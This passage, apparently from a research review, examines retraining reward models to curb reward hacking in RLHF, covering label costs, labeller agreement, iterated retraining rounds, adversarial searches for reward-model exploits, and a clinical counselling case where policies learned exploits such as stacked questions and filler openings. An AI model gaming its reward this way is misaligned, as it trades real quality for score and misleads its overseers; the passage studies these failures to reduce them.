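| He and colleagues | 528, 775 or 811, depending on the reward model | An equal number of ordinary pairs | The original human label, checked by GPT-4o after rewriting |
| Clinical counselling | About 15,000 | About 30,000 | A language model's check against the list of penalties |

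Rewriting and checking 3,000 candidates for RM-Mistral-7B took He and colleagues about 6,000 calls to GPT-4o, or about eight for each of the 775 pairs they kept.

In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, around 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. They suspect that the adversarial answers are so similar that the reward model overfits to them. A developer with a larger budget might therefore do better to pay for a second kind of search for adversarial answers than for more pairs from the first.

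The clinical experiment used far more pairs, but they also took little work to make, because the policy run had already produced the answers and the penalty checks. Each preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. The rejected answer was to the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty. However, an answer can score in the top quarter because of an exploit that is not yet on the list, and the new pair then trains the reward model to prefer it.

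### The price and speed of labels

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference pair costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided the crowdworker bill from a 2022 red-teaming project, at least $60,000, by the project's 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Red teaming means trying to provoke harmful answers, so the price probably covers writing prompts as well as comparing answers. It covers only labour, not recruitment or management.

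One open model wrote the synthetic pairs and another labelled them, at a cost of 1.0 cent per pair for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. Labelling accounted for almost all of this cost because the second model compared each pair 32 times and the majority result became the label.

At these prices, human labels for 1,000 adversarial pairs would cost about $1,300, and labels from a language model would cost $10. Labelling the 15,000 clinical pairs would cost $19,500 with people and about $150 with a language model. An Adv-RM round needs 224 A100-hours, which would cost about $450 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Human labels would then be the largest expense in a round for 8-billion-parameter models, but compute would probably cost more for much larger ones.

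Careful comparison is slow. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a team of 29 professional annotators who could look up facts and use other tools. Each ranked about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes. Each ranking covers three pairs, so that is 4 minutes per pair. If a corrective pair also took 4 minutes and two people labelled each one, 1,000 pairs would take about 17 person-days, or just over half a day for the whole team. The team would need nearly nine days for 15,000 pairs.

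These estimates treat every pair as equally hard. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it is unrealistic. Adversarial pairs could be very easy or very hard to judge. People can reject an answer without punctuation at a glance, but finding one false claim in a polished legal answer may take longer than 12 minutes.

### How far labellers agree

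Low agreement between labellers raises the cost of retraining because developers must pay for several labels per pair when single labels are unreliable. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two co-authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summarisation ones, compared with about half expected by chance. A language-model judge agreed with each of them on 66 to 78%, about as often as they agreed with each other. With 50 comparisons per task, each rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points. The test covered the judge that evaluated the finished policies, not the model that labelled the synthetic training pairs.

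*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates from a project that curated 40 million preference pairs. The project separated objective questions, such as those about facts or code, from subjective ones.

| Source of labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People and language models together | 93% | 84% |

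In the combined process, people verified some of the pairs using search engines and language models. Other language models then labelled similar pairs, using up to eight of the verified ones as examples. The process also looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's known errors, which is close to what a round of retraining needs. It beat human labels by 12 points on objective pairs and 8 on subjective ones, so paying people to verify a small set of pairs may be better value than paying them to label everything.

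Domain experts are a natural choice when ordinary annotators cannot recognise a bad answer. Clinical psychologists supplied the annotations for the original clinical reward model, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* does not report their pay, speed or agreement. It cites other research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language-model answers, despite sharing a calibrated rubric. If experts agree that poorly, one label per pair would not be enough for that kind of question, and each additional expert would add to the cost.

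Rules that need no human labels, like the one in Adv-RM, avoid this cost but may label some pairs wrongly. People failed to confirm up to a fifth of the attack pairs on large reward models (200 in every 1,000). A developer could estimate the error rate by paying people to label a random 100 pairs, which would cost about $130 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. If the true rate were 20%, the estimate would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the estimate were high, the developer could tighten the filter or pay for a full check.

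The value of a better label is less clear. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies with DPO on either human or synthetic preference pairs, spending the same amount on each. Synthetic pairs did as well or better at every budget up to $1,000, which buys only 769 human pairs. Human pairs overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three models once the budget reached $13,000, but never did so on summarisation. These were ordinary pairs for training policies directly, so the result may not hold for pairs aimed at a reward model's errors. Banerjee and colleagues leave small amounts of targeted human data to future work.

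### Delay to the training run

The stages of a round must run in sequence, because the search needs a finished reward model and the new reward model is trained on the pairs from the search. By the times Bukharin and colleagues report, ordinary RLHF takes 16 hours, 4 for the reward model and 12 for the policy. Each round adds another 16 hours before training of the final policy can start, so two rounds bring the total to 48 hours. Extra processors would shorten each stage but would not let the stages overlap.

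Banerjee and colleagues note that human labelling also lengthens development. If developers find an exploit halfway through a 12-hour policy run on 16 A100 processors and start again with a new reward model, they lose 96 A100-hours in addition to the resources used for the retraining round. Having a judge apply penalties during training avoids this restart, but the judge uses resources throughout the run. None of these studies measured the delay to a commercial training run, where paying staff while they wait and postponing a release could cost more than the compute.

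### Scores that no longer compare

A retrained reward model scores answers on a new scale. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the average score can shift, and the differences can grow or shrink. A score of 3 from the old model and a 3 from the new one may therefore describe answers of different quality.

Settings that depend on the reward scale then need rechecking. If retraining halves all the reward gaps between answers and β stays the same, the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward, and the policy will move less. A developer could mistake this for greater robustness. In Adv-RM, the threshold for a successful attack and the normalisation of the scores both come from the target reward model, so they need recalculating in every round.

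Developers can make the old and retrained reward models' scores partly comparable by scoring a fixed set of old answers with both models and rescaling the scores so that their averages and spreads match. This takes little compute, but the scores are still not equivalent because the models also rank some answers differently, which is the purpose of retraining. Earlier training curves can be compared with new ones only on a gold score that has not changed. None of the studies quantifies this loss of comparability.

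### Quality lost through overcorrection

Corrective pairs can also make a reward model worse at judging responses in general, as may happen when the pairs always reject lists or flattery. Changes in general accuracy are hard to attribute to the corrective pairs, because further training on any pairs can alter accuracy. As a control, He and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on ordinary pairs alone, which helps separate the two effects. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench, which they used to test general judging ability.

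| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With debiased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 70.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points with the debiased pairs but 1.9 without them, so the debiased pairs probably did not cause the loss. The Skywork model ended 1.2 points below its control. The debiased pairs improved its resistance to known exploits by only 0.4 points more than ordinary pairs did, so the round was not worthwhile for that model unless the differences are noise. It started as the most resistant of the three models and had the least to gain.

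Adv-RM's small rise on RewardBench was likewise uneven across categories. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat questions and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. A one-point loss may matter little if the policy can train for longer without getting worse, but a developer needs the results of a policy run as well as the benchmark scores to judge that.

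## Repeating the cycle: gains over successive rounds and the exploits that follow

One round of retraining corrects the errors that one search or one policy exposed. The new reward model has errors of its own, so developers may have to repeat the round, at about the same cost each time. In simulations, the first two or three rounds help a good deal and later ones add little. Retraining on exploits that a real clinical policy used did not stop the next policy from hacking the new reward model.

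### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues studied iterated RLHF, the looser form of retraining in which nobody searches for exploits. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score and stood in for human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
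2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model, always starting from the same base, trains on the comparisons.
4. A policy trains on that reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The experiment had four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every configuration. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model reached about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. When the policy restarted from the base model in every round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed above zero even at high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy's score and the gold score shrank with each round, but most configurations gained little after the third. Some over-optimisation remained in the fourth round in every configuration.

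Average scores show only part of the problem, and Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards. In every round, the two distributions drew closer while the policy's answers resembled the reward model's training data, then moved apart at high KL divergence. They separated fastest in the first round, so retraining kept the reward model reliable for more of the policy's training, though not for all of it.

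Having more comparisons could explain some of the improvement, but is unlikely to explain all of it. One configuration trained each reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, and its policies still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Comparisons of the current policy's answers are therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting model's answers.

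The gold model both labelled the comparisons and graded the policies, so the labels were always consistent with the measure of success. Human labels would contain mistakes and disagreements, so rounds that use them might bring smaller gains.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

From the second round on, a developer has several datasets, reward models and policies to choose from. Wolf and colleagues tested different ways of using each.

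| Decision | Options tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | All rounds together, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or the latest round only | All rounds together gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Which reward model to optimise | The latest one, the mean score of all of them, their lowest score, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the 70-million-parameter models |
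| Where the policy starts | The base policy, the last trained policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The base policy was the most reliable |

Reward-model training takes longer each round if all earlier comparisons are kept. The fourth reward model trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. With one pass over the data per round, the four rounds process 10,000 comparisons in total instead of 4,000. Sampling a fixed number of comparisons from all rounds avoids this increase but performed only slightly better than using the latest round alone.

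Combining the reward models from earlier rounds was a weak substitute for pooling their data. It worked better with the 160-million-parameter reward models, where by the fourth round optimising the mean or lowest score came close to matching pooled data. Combining models also makes policy training slower with each round, because every past reward model has to score every answer.

The choice of starting policy mattered most when policies had over-optimised in an early round. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then, their answers were much less varied, which left reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reward. Policies that restarted from the base improved in every round with the same data-sampling method.

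Blending the weights worked better on average. With an equal blend, for example, the next policy starts midway between the last round's initial and final weights. Gold scores rose steadily over the rounds, but seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover, even with blending. Wolf and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from each round's new starting point rather than from the base model, so it gave less protection because the policy's distance from the base model could build up over the rounds.

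Restarting from the base in each round also discards what the last policy learned, including its real improvements, and the new policy has to relearn them within the same number of steps. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might overtake restarting after more rounds or with larger reward models, but they did not run enough rounds to find out.

Unlike continued training, a restart also tests whether the repaired reward works for a fresh policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites earlier work by McKinney and colleagues in which reward functions learned alongside one policy failed to train another from scratch. But new policies trained with the paper's own repaired reward functions, using different random seeds, came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. In glucose monitoring,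 however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair process had. The paper recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

Wolf and colleagues also considered whether the rounds would eventually converge. In theory, they could reach a stable reward model, one that would not change if developers retrained it on the answers of a policy optimised against it. Such a model would not suffer from over-optimisation. An earlier theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks that condition, since a small change in the scores can make a very different answer the best one.

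### A search that runs out of attacks

Adversarial retraining can also stop because the search for exploits no longer finds any. Bukharin and colleagues attacked each retrained reward model with a new adversarial policy. The attack's success rate, as judged by DeepSeek-R1, fell with each round. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

The policies trained on these reward models improved over the same two rounds, and further rounds brought minimal gains. Policy quality fell with more than about 1,000 pairs from the same search.

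Exploits may remain even though the attack failed, because the search misses errors that both of its reward models share. A useful third round would therefore need a different search.

### Retraining on 20 exploits from a real policy

The iterated study used ordinary comparisons, and many of Adv-RM's exploits were stranger than anything an ordinary policy writes. The clinical counselling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* instead tests retraining on exploits that a policy picked up during its own training. A team based mainly at Sword Health, a healthcare company, ran it with a policy that writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient.

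The language model that reviewed the policy's replies during training listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to reward. These included asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length, explaining how an exercise affects the nervous system without being asked, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so".

By the end of training on the original reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one of these behaviours, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. About 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none before training. A counsellor who begins most replies with the same word sounds mechanical. The largest fall on the MindEval benchmark was on the scale for natural, unformulaic communication.

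The team then trained a new reward model on the original comparisons plus about 15,000 pairs that rejected these behaviours. Its accuracy on the general test set was only 0.13 points higher than the previous model's.

As with the first policy, the MindEval score of a policy trained on the new reward model rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept rising. Adding 50% more pairs, all aimed at known exploits, had not prevented reward hacking. The team's analysis covers whether the decline returned, but not whether retraining delayed it or made it milder, which is the benefit that Wolf and colleagues observed.

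### How new the new exploits were

The team ran the same review on a policy trained with the new reward model and listed 15 behaviours. They call these "mostly different" from the original 20, but the descriptions in the two lists overlap more than that phrase suggests.

| Relation to the original 20 | Behaviours listed after retraining |
|---|---|
| Close repeats (5) | Several questions in one reply (two entries); restating the patient's words before a question (two entries); explaining the clinical rationale |
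| Partial overlaps (5) | Offering a choice of answers inside a question; interpreting beyond what the patient said; opening with an interpretation; elaborate hypothetical scenarios; detailed action plans |
| Apparent reversals (2) | Replies of a word or two, such as "Night."; brief sign-offs with little content |
| No clear counterpart (3) | Praising the patient's remark as "really useful"; asking what an exercise felt like before the patient has tried it; abstract questions about inner experience |

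About two thirds of the second list resembles something in the first, so "mostly different" describes the wording better than the behaviours. For example, "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists with nearly identical descriptions. Sorting the behaviours takes judgement, and another reader might move some entries.

Even the differences may not come from retraining, because two lists made with the original reward model differ about as much. The team made the other list from a run where the policy held several turns of conversation with a simulated patient. Sorted in the same way, around nine of its 13 entries resemble the original 20, much the same proportion as after retraining, and the team describes it as "partly the same" as the first list. Two entries concern exaggerated praise, so praise was already an exploit before retraining. The conversations in the multi-turn run were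 also longer, which may explain some of the difference.

The reviewing model's prompt may exaggerate the repeats because it lists typical patterns to look for, including inflated length, stacked questions and formulaic openers and closers. A model with this prompt is likely to report stacked questions even if they have become much less common, and the second list doesn't show how often each behaviour occurred.

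Eight of the original 20 behaviours have no counterpart in the second list, among them filler openings, hedged questions and overuse of dashes. Retraining may have removed these, but the reviewer saw only 32 replies at a time and may have missed some. Both lists also come from runs in which the policy received penalties for each behaviour once the reviewer had listed it. A more direct test would count the original 20 behaviours in replies from a policy trained on the new reward model without penalties, as the team did for the original reward model.

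Retraining is more likely to have created the very short replies than any other exploit. Twelve of the 20 original descriptions mention added length as a fault, so many of the new pairs probably taught the reward model to prefer the shorter reply. A reward model that learned to favour brevity in general would overrate a reply such as "Talk soon." Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when a reward model trained on pairs that always rejected lists came to undervalue lists. The penalties could also have pushed the policy towards short replies. However, the team's review of the earlier run, which used penalties with the original reward model, did not list brevity, so the new reward model probably contributed.

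### How hard a test it was

The experiment is good evidence that one round of retraining aimed at known exploits can fail to stop reward hacking. It is weaker evidence about how well retraining could work, because the team's method of building preference pairs probably limited the correction.

The preferred replies all scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected replies could have any score. If the rejected replies had scored no better than random ones, the model would already have ranked the preferred reply higher in about 88% of pairs. The true share was probably lower because exploits tend to score well. Still, many of the 15,000 pairs must have confirmed rankings that were already correct, and such pairs have little effect on training. Bukharin and colleagues keep only pairs that contradict the current ranking, and they needed just 1,000.

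Choosing the preferred replies by the original reward model's score may also have carried over exploits missing from the list, such as praise. Human judges or an independent reward model could have filtered out replies that used these exploits.

It is also unclear how well the new reward model learned to reject the 20 behaviours, because the team reports no accuracy on held-out pairs built around the exploits. If it still overrated stacked questions, the policy could still gain reward from them without finding a new exploit. The problem would then be an incomplete correction rather than an endless supply of new exploits.

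The team retrained only once, in one domain. Wolf and colleagues saw gains until about the third round, and Adv-RM worked best after two rounds. Pairs made from the 15 behaviours in the second list would have been the natural start of another round, and might have corrected the preference for very short replies.

Others cannot easily check the result, because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary. The team also proposes a rival method, which applies penalties while the policy trains, and reports that it did better than using either reward model alone. Proposing a rival method is no reason to doubt the measurements, but researchers trying to make retraining work would probably have tried a second round or chosen pairs more strictly.

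### How developers refresh their reward models

Some developers routinely collect new human comparisons during training. Wolf and colleagues trace the practice to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2022 that their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers because the training data contained few comparisons of such answers. The Anthropic team repeatedly collected comparisons of answers from newer policies, retrained the reward model and trained the next policy from the base model. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 2 in 2023, collecting human comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the chat model.

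More recent reports differ in what they update. *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds human labels in stages, without waiting for a policy to exploit the latest reward model. The most detailed account of a full cycle is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025.

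For each version, Meta samples recent conversations and has annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. It retrains the reward models on the accumulated comparisons and uses them to train the next chat model, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rather than the previous version. Meta thus keeps old comparisons and restarts the policy each round, as in the most reliable configuration in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

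The process includes some protection against superficial exploits. Meta limits how much the two replies in a generated comparison can differ in length and number of emojis. Its developers also track features, such as stock phrases, that are more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones, and update the list as the model changes.

Even so, the reward models consistently overestimated progress. When Meta compared successive versions with their immediate predecessors before the public launch, annotators preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, whereas the reward models scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Progress was real but slow, with the win rate against GPT-4o in human evaluations rising from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

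After the launch, Meta tested each of the next eight versions for a week on randomly chosen users, measuring how many engaged with the characters (breadth) and how much those users engaged (depth). Seven of the eight improved on the version before. The exception was version 12, which the reward model scored unusually highly on user conversations.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
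|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had over-optimised the reward model on the kind of conversation its training data came from. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat 65% as the upper limit and regard a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again.

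The reward model was therefore still not safe to optimise without restraint after eleven earlier versions. Meta responded by optimising less in each round and collecting new comparisons before going further. The 65% limit is based on one failure among eight launches, so another product might need a different figure. The weekly tests compare whole versions, which differ in training data and methods as well as in the reward model, so they cannot show how much the new comparisons contributed.

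Engagement is also a questionable gold score, because a character that flatters users or discourages them from leaving might raise both measures without giving better replies. Meta's results show that repeated rounds can keep improving what a company measures, but they are weaker evidence that the replies improved in ways users would endorse.

### Patching written rules

A related experiment ran for many more rounds but did not use a preference reward model. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose strategies under simulated regulations, such as rules on drug patents or airline tickets. A language model simulated and scored the outcome of each strategy. Whenever the policy found a loophole, the researchers added a written patch to the rules, and any later strategy that broke a patch received no reward.

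In five of the 72 environments, training ran for 100 iterations instead of 10. The best scores mostly came early, but the policy kept finding loopholes until the end. Many of the later ones reused an earlier trick in a form that complied with the wording of the patches. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, for instance, the policy adapted the same basic exploit to each patch.

This resembles the return of stacked questions after the clinical reward model was retrained, but written patches and retraining work differently. A written patch forbids what its wording covers and leaves all other scoring unchanged. Retraining adjusts a learned scoring function, so pairs that reject one padded reply can also lower the scores of padded replies that nobody has listed. The same pairs can lower the scores of good long replies, a side effect that a narrowly worded patch would avoid.

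## Why new exploits outpace retraining

In the clinical counselling experiment, one round of retraining on known exploits did not stop the next policy from hacking the reward model. Several mechanisms could produce this result, and they call for different remedies. Adding more preference pairs of the same kind should help if the only problem is that many errors remain, but it will not help if the pairs contain the labeller's own mistakes.

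### Optimisation selects the errors that remain

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Picking high-scoring answers favours high quality, but it also favours large positive errors, so the largest errors matter much more than the average one. Retraining removes the largest errors that developers have found, and the policy then learns to exploit the next largest.

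Correcting a reward model's largest errors can gain little, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the model scores 1,000 equally good answers with independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. The largest error will be about 3.2 on average. If developers correct the ten largest exactly, the largest remaining error will still be about 2.3. Reducing it to 1.3 takes 100 corrections in total.

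This result assumes that errors are independent, so each correction fixes only one answer. But exploits are patterns, and one pattern can inflate the scores of many answers. Suppose instead that the 1,000 answers fall into 50 patterns of 20 answers each, and that all answers in a pattern share the same error. The largest error is then about 2.2, and after developers correct the ten worst patterns, the largest remaining error is about 0.8. Ten corrections therefore reduce the largest error by nearly two thirds, compared with less than a third when errors are independent.

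Real reward models probably lie between these cases. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack also protected against similar attacks, but much less against different ones. This suggests that there are many separate patterns, each covering a fair number of answers.

A policy also samples more replies than a set of pairs can cover. In the clinical experiment of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the policy produced 102,400 replies in a run (200 steps of 512 replies), while the team added about 15,000 corrective pairs, which contain about 30,000 replies. An exploit that occurs in one reply out of 10,000 would appear about ten times in such a run even if nothing reinforced it, and about three times in the pairs if the team had drawn their replies at random.

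A new exploit may need to appear only a few times for the model to learn it, because training compares each reply with 15 others to the same prompt. A reply's advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours it, is its reward minus the average reward of all 16 replies. If one reply scores 3 points above 15 equal ones, its advantage is 2.8 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.2.

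The two totals are not directly comparable, though, because many of the 102,400 replies differ little from one another and a well-chosen preference pair can correct the scores of many similar replies. The comparison still shows that developers cannot correct the policy's replies one by one, so retraining has to rely on corrections that generalise.

Selection alone also does not explain why answers get worse. Suppose quality varies as much as error across the 1,000 answers, and the two are independent. The top-scoring answer then has, on average, a quality of 2.3 and an error of 2.3. Its score overstates its quality, but it is still a very good answer. The gold score falls only under further conditions, for example if a few errors are far larger than a normal distribution would produce, or if errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data.

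### The next policy moves beyond the pairs

Corrective pairs come from answers that an earlier policy wrote or that a search found by attacking the earlier reward model, and the next policy may write different ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) cites two studies in which learned reward functions failed to generalise beyond the behaviour in their training data. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards answers that the training data barely covers.

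Retraining can itself cause such a shift, by removing an exploit that had been hiding another. For a reward R and a KL coefficient β, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is known exactly:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The table applies this formula to an invented case with two exploits and β = 0.5. Exploit A is fairly common in the starting model's answers and scores 4 points higher than a sound answer. Exploit B is rarer and scores 3 points higher. Retraining then corrects A completely and leaves B unchanged.

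| Kind of answer | Starting model | Policy trained on the old reward model | Policy trained on the new reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98.9% | 3.2% | 70.5% |
| Exploit A | 1.0% | 95.5% | 0.7% |
| Exploit B | 0.1% | 1.3% | 28.8% |

The reward model overrates B by the same amount in both rounds, but B was rare in the first because most answers used A. A reviewer who reads 32 answers from the first policy has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing B, so the developers would probably make no preference pairs that penalise it. The first round was still worthwhile because it raised the share of sound answers from 3% to 70%. With only two exploits, a second round would be enough to fix both. The number of rounds a real reward model needs depends on how many other exploits the first one hides.

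Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not reliably solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues restate a standard result that, for a finite set of answers and a fixed distribution of comparisons, the fitted scores converge on the true ones as the number of comparisons grows without limit. But they also prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a case with three answers in which the fitted reward model has at least a 9% chance of an expected loss arbitrarily far above the best possible.

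Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which one answer is so rare that the dataset should contain, on average, about one comparison involving it. The dataset contains exactly one about 37% of the time, and that comparison favours the wrong answer 27% of the time, so there is about a 10% chance that the only comparison involving the rare answer is misleading. They regard this as a model of cases where there are no more samples than things to learn and some of those things have little data. Preference data for language models fits that description, because the possible answers far outnumber any collection of pairs.

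Developers can respond by updating the preference data as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues did this in their four simulated rounds, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each time but never closed. Distribution shift is therefore a reason to expect several rounds of retraining, but it does not show that they are futile.

### Corrections that overshoot

Corrective pairs can also create errors. Suppose people choose the answer with a list in 600 of 1,000 pairs that are otherwise evenly matched. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when a list adds log(600/400) = 0.41 to the score. Developers who think the reward model overrates lists then add 1,000 pairs in which the list always loses. Lists now win 600 of 2,000 comparisons, so the loss is smallest when a list changes the score by log(600/1,400) = −0.85. The retrained reward model penalises lists, although people still mildly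 prefer them.

The size of the penalty therefore depends on how many pairs the developers added, not on how much people like lists. If a feature occurs only in the new pairs, responses with that feature are never preferred. The loss then keeps falling as the penalty grows, and only the length of training or regularisation limits the penalty. This probably explains the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, and the clinical policy's very short replies after its reward model had trained on many pairs that rejected long ones.

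Overshooting is largely avoidable. Developers can measure how often people favour the feature, add pairs until the reward model matches that rate, and include some pairs in which the better answer has the feature. This requires an extra set of human judgements for each feature.

### Corrections that shift the bias elsewhere

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still lead the policy to exploit a different superficial feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution. Superficial features are partly informative about quality and correlate with one another, so a policy that can no longer gain from one can often gain from another.

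One experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from each score for every 100 tokens. It used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, which requires written answers to factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so ordinary training on the reward model did not cause the changes.

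The experiment used a strong length penalty instead of retraining on pairs. With λ = 4, a cautious sentence of 25 tokens lowers the score by a full point. The policy may have dropped its caveats only because they added length. If so, its confidence was a direct effect of rewarding brevity, not a second bias already in the reward model. Either way, correcting for length made the answers less accurate.

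Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the policy's true reward and whether other superficial features shift.

| True reward of the new policy | Other features stay put | Another feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays level | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

One proof shows that no score on a fixed set of test answers can separate success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers that the new policy goes on to write, and two corrected reward models can agree on the whole test set but differ beyond it. A second proof shows that testing on answers from the optimised policy while tracking several features does separate the outcomes. Of 30 published works on correcting biases, none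 reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

Correcting many biases at once leaves the policy fewer features to exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) observes that most methods address a single named bias, but Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tackled several together in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They found the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with known biases and suppressed them during scoring, which changed fewer than 2% of the neurons. The reward model became less sensitive to the biases without performing worse elsewhere on reward-model benchmarks. Edited reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters were then used to label preferences for training language models. These language models did about as well on AlpacaEval and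 MT-Bench as those trained on labels from a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model.

This is good evidence that a correction can reduce one listed bias without worsening another, but it is weaker evidence about unlisted biases. Lamparth and colleagues' proof also applies to corrections of several features at once, so a developer would still have to check the trained policy's outputs.

### Errors inherited from the labeller

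Every corrective pair needs a labeller, human or automated, to decide which answer is worse, and the retrained reward model learns that labeller's mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose 90% of careful readers would reject an exploit, and the labeller flips one label in five at random. The sound answer then wins 74% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The fitted reward gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0, but the sound answer still scores higher.

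Systematic mistakes can reverse the order. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used three language models as judges, each chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% or more of pairs, while people chose it in about half. A reward model fitted to labels that favour flattery 75% of the time would score the flattering answer log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 points higher, all else being equal. More pairs from the same judge would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

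Each kind of labeller introduces its own errors. Human labellers have biases, such as the annotators' preference for lists. Wang and colleagues point out that when a language model supplies the labels, the reward inherits that model's blind spots, and the policy can learn to produce replies that the labelling model favours. The old reward model, which helped to choose the preferred replies in the clinical experiment, is the riskiest labeller because retraining is meant to remove its errors.

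*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that using an ensemble of reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models often share systematic errors. Wang and colleagues suggest, as part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking, that repeated rounds can settle into a state where the policy and evaluator share the same blind spots. The clinical experiment is compatible with this hypothesis but cannot test it, because it had only one round.

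An imperfect labeller is useful if it is right more often than the current reward model on the pairs it labels. Its mistakes should also differ from those of other checks. If two labellers each miss 20% of exploits, 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. Two labellers with unrelated mistakes therefore catch more exploits than two slightly more accurate labellers that make the same mistakes.

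### The limits of counterfactual pairs

Before anyone applied counterfactual data to reward models, researchers in language processing used it on a related problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They asked people to edit examples just enough to change the right answer, to try to make a classifier rely on meaning instead of accidental patterns.

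Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that adding edited examples improved generalisation no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make a model less robust on difficult examples.

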